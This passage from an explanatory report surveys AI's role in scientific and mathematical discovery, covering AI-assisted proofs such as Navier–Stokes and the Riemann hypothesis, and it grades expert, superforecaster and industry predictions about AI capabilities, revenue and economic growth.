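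A simulation can't include a mechanism that nobody knows about, so it would be least useful for diseases whose causes are still unclear. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue more generally that the world is far more complicated than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world itself. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* calls this their "big world hypothesis".

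A flawed simulation can still teach an AI how to plan experiments and when to give up on a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models in simulated research settings could extend known results but consistently missed signs that an earlier hypothesis was wrong. Practice in simulations might correct that, even if the simulations aren't accurate enough to identify a cure.

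So slow testing looks like the most durable of these limits, though it hardly affects mathematics or software.

### What counts as a discovery

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (June 2025) predicted that AI's contributions would stay ambiguous. The commentary argued that chaining together known facts is an easy way to produce a correct new result, but that interesting results are hard to produce. What researchers find interesting depends partly on taste and fashion. Many of AI's best-known successes, such as AlphaFold, solved hard but well-understood computational problems, which a sceptic could attribute to a very good calculator. A better sign of understanding would be an idea that makes people say "I get it now" and build on it.

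The commentary expressed doubt that an indisputable case would come soon. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 17 months later, and it is indisputable at least in correctness and importance, because independent programs have checked it and nobody can call the hypothesis trivial. Much as the commentary had described, a researcher got an answer far beyond what he could have produced himself. The case is still open by the "I get it now" standard, since mathematicians are only beginning to understand the proof. The 25 Fields medallists who criticised AI companies in September also treated understanding as the real goal.

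The commentary was right that credit would be hard to assign. With the Riemann hypothesis, people who think the idea is the discovery will credit Alpöge, while those who think the proof is the discovery will give Claude a large share. More evidence wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both groups agree about what happened.

The useful economic measure is how much human time a result still takes. The Riemann proof took about six weeks of a specialist's time, which saves an enormous amount of time whoever gets the credit. But few people could have replaced that specialist, so on this evidence a thousand such projects would still need a thousand such specialists, or a few working for a very long time.

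## Forecasts and how they have fared

Some people in these arguments have also made predictions with dates. Most of the predictions whose dates have passed are about mathematics, where AI advanced faster in 2026 than most forecasters outside the AI companies expected.

### Two predictions from OpenAI

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Fortune (2025) reported that some people accused him of shameless hype. The first prediction had come true by May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. But almost any new proof would have counted as a novel insight, and Altman's own company could decide how much to spend to get one.

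In January 2026 Kevin Weil, then head of OpenAI's science team, told MIT Technology Review that he didn't think models were "there yet". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) presented this as an admission that models couldn't find anything new. A reader pointed out in the comments that Weil was talking about a "game-changing" discovery, and that he was optimistic models would get there.

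OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result less than eight months later. Weil may still have been right when he spoke, because the result came from a newer model. The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* reports that he predicted in the same interview that 2026 would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering. That prediction has held up well for mathematics and less well for the laboratory sciences.

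### Betting on a Millennium problem

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys "superforecasters", most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in an American intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

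LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, in August and September 2025, how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar answers, but the experts disagreed widely among themselves. For 2030, a quarter of them said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of their answers ran from 30% to 81%.

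Other forecasters were also cautious. In July 2025 traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave a 31% chance of "yes" on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires an AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median answer of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

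OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution three months after that, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Neither result counts yet under LEAP's rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute has to declare the problem solved, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The Clay institute's only award so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after publication, and a wait that long would push Navier–Stokes past 2030.

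This rule explains the low answers for 2027 and some of the caution about 2030, but it matters much less for 2040. The experts' medians imply even odds by around 2037, or a proof in about the mid-2030s after subtracting two or three years for the wait. The first proof came a year after the survey.

The reasons people gave also help to explain the error. Many pessimists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, but that human rate was a poor guide to what thousands of AI agents could do. Others thought the problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that current kinds of AI couldn't make. Optimists often argued that proofs are easy to check and that mathematics has a clear structure, and those arguments have held up better.

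Forecasters also disagreed about whether to believe Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Mayland says this remark influenced his forecast more than anything else, while most pessimists ignored or dismissed it. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis was right about the problem, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes, and off by only about two months on the date, but a rival company solved it. Company leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic, but they also know what their laboratories are working on.

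### A discovery from start to finish

The annual *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. In 2025 it predicted that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery, carrying out the whole process from hypothesis to experiments to paper. Before the grading, State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* set out the conditions for success. People could choose the broad field and provide the laboratory, but the central idea had to come from the AI. A correct answer to a question chosen by people would fall just short.

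State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gave a verdict of "partial". There were reported discoveries from Edison Scientific, Google's Gemini Co-Scientist and a system from Zhejiang University, but scientists didn't broadly agree that they were significant. The verdict doesn't mention Navier–Stokes, which wouldn't have qualified because people chose the question.

"Partial" seems fair. The best mathematical results of 2026 were important, but they answered questions that people had asked long before. Ross King's group connected its laboratory robot Eve to language models, and the resulting system chose its own questions about yeast and tested the answers in living cells, but those answers were minor. Claude's discovery of the ART repeats in viral DNA came closer to being both important and self-directed, but its importance depends on what the repeats do, which nobody knows yet.

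The State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions since 2018, of which 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Its authors grade the predictions themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial marks. Most of the wrong predictions erred more on timing than on direction. For example, the authors predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. This happened, but it took longer.

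### Growth, revenue and jobs

The economic predictions are harder to grade because most of them aren't due yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises a survey of 560 people: 401 members of the general public, 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with very good records. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

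The working paper of the same name reports that the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American growth of 2.5% a year. The usual official and private forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Growing at 2.5% instead of 2.0% for ten years makes the economy about 5% larger, a useful gain but far smaller than the growth in Binder's calculations. The median employee of an AI company gave the same figure as the median economist, so the large disagreements about growth aren't simply between the industry and everyone else.

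The effect on growth so far has been modest, as most of these people expected. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP in 2025 and will add a similar amount in 2026. AI spending can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, so the estimate is weak evidence about the work AI is doing.

Forecasters did much worse at predicting AI companies' sales. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Figures in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model announced around the time of the survey.

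| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 41% |
| Score on fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Score on professional hacking exercises (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
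| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these people expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI thinks the main reason was that revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. Because $30 billion is only about 0.1% of US GDP, a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of two about AI revenue and still be almost exactly right about economic growth.

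### Which errors were larger

So far, outside forecasters have made larger errors about AI's abilities, especially in mathematics, than about its effect on the whole economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found similar errors in a 2022 tournament, where participants underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks. Superforecasters underestimated it most, so their good records on political events didn't help them much with AI.

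AI company leaders and other prominent figures have mostly made the opposite mistake about work, predicting changes too early. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five well-known predictions by September. The only hit was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. But the pattern matches events in mathematics, which have so far contradicted Erdil and Barnett's prediction that ordinary jobs would be automated before research.

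This record is too short to support a strong conclusion. The discovery forecasts look bad mainly because a single surprise, in one field in one year, affected most of them at once, so they are closer to one test of forecasters' judgement than to a dozen separate tests. One event also can't show that a probability was wrong, since things with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

The economic record is even less informative about which forecasters to trust, because both sides would expect modest growth in 2026. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth stays near its usual rate for decades, while people who expect explosive growth mostly expect it only after machines can do nearly all work. Forecasts of 2.5% growth could therefore turn out as wrong as the mathematics forecasts did, but the error would take several more years to show.

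### Predictions still open

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that LEAP's expert panel made in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that has such tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

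The same survey gives a reason to expect that date to move earlier. Its experts predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time human experts need. The starting figure was an hour and a half, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Since the previous summer, the experts had also raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040, but only from 7.9 to 8.1 on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8.

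*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) predicts that in 2027 an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. The report also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still set the tasks and supervised that work, so the AI's share could keep rising without the prediction coming true.

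LEAP's experts expect slower change in medicine. Their median forecast is that drugs discovered with AI will earn 1.6% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expect 45% in 2040, and drug discovery is one of the few subjects on which they are more optimistic than the experts. The early figures are low more because approval is slow than because forecasters doubt AI, since most drugs that will sell in 2027 entered trials years ago.

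Some researchers expect AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* describes the biologist Hiroaki Kitano's 2016 challenge to build, by 2050, a system that makes such a discovery without human intervention. Ross King, who helps to organise the challenge, is almost certain that AI will succeed but unsure whether it will take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse says it will happen "by 2030 at the latest".

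Sceptics in the same article include Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who dismisses as hype the idea that AI will do this without human scientists. Doug Downey and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested 57 AI agents, which completed about 70% of individual research tasks but only 1% of whole projects. Those agents date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems would probably do much better.

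Rodriques's date still looks too early. AI has done best in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. He thinks the most likely breakthroughs are in new materials or in diseases such as Alzheimer's, but an Alzheimer's treatment would have to be in patients very soon to be shown to work by 2030. A discovery about how a disease works could come faster, but scientists often take years to agree that such a discovery matters.

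P versus NP is open too, and two prominent complexity theorists disagree about how long it will stay open. Both believe that P and NP differ. On 25 November 2026, two days after the proofs that VP and VNP differ, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he now feels "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof is not far off. Lance Fortnow sees no good approach to a proof. In "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown" (December 2026), he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

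The age and fame of P versus NP are no longer strong reasons for doubt, since AI helped to settle two other Millennium problems within three months. The lack of an approach is a better reason. Experts already had promising routes to a breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, and Alpöge began the Riemann project with an idea for combining two existing methods. If nobody has a comparable starting point for P versus NP, those successes are weaker evidence about it. But VP versus VNP had been stuck for more than forty years before Claude proved it, and that favours Aaronson. A proof could show that Fortnow is wrong at any time, but Aaronson set no date by which his forecast would fail.
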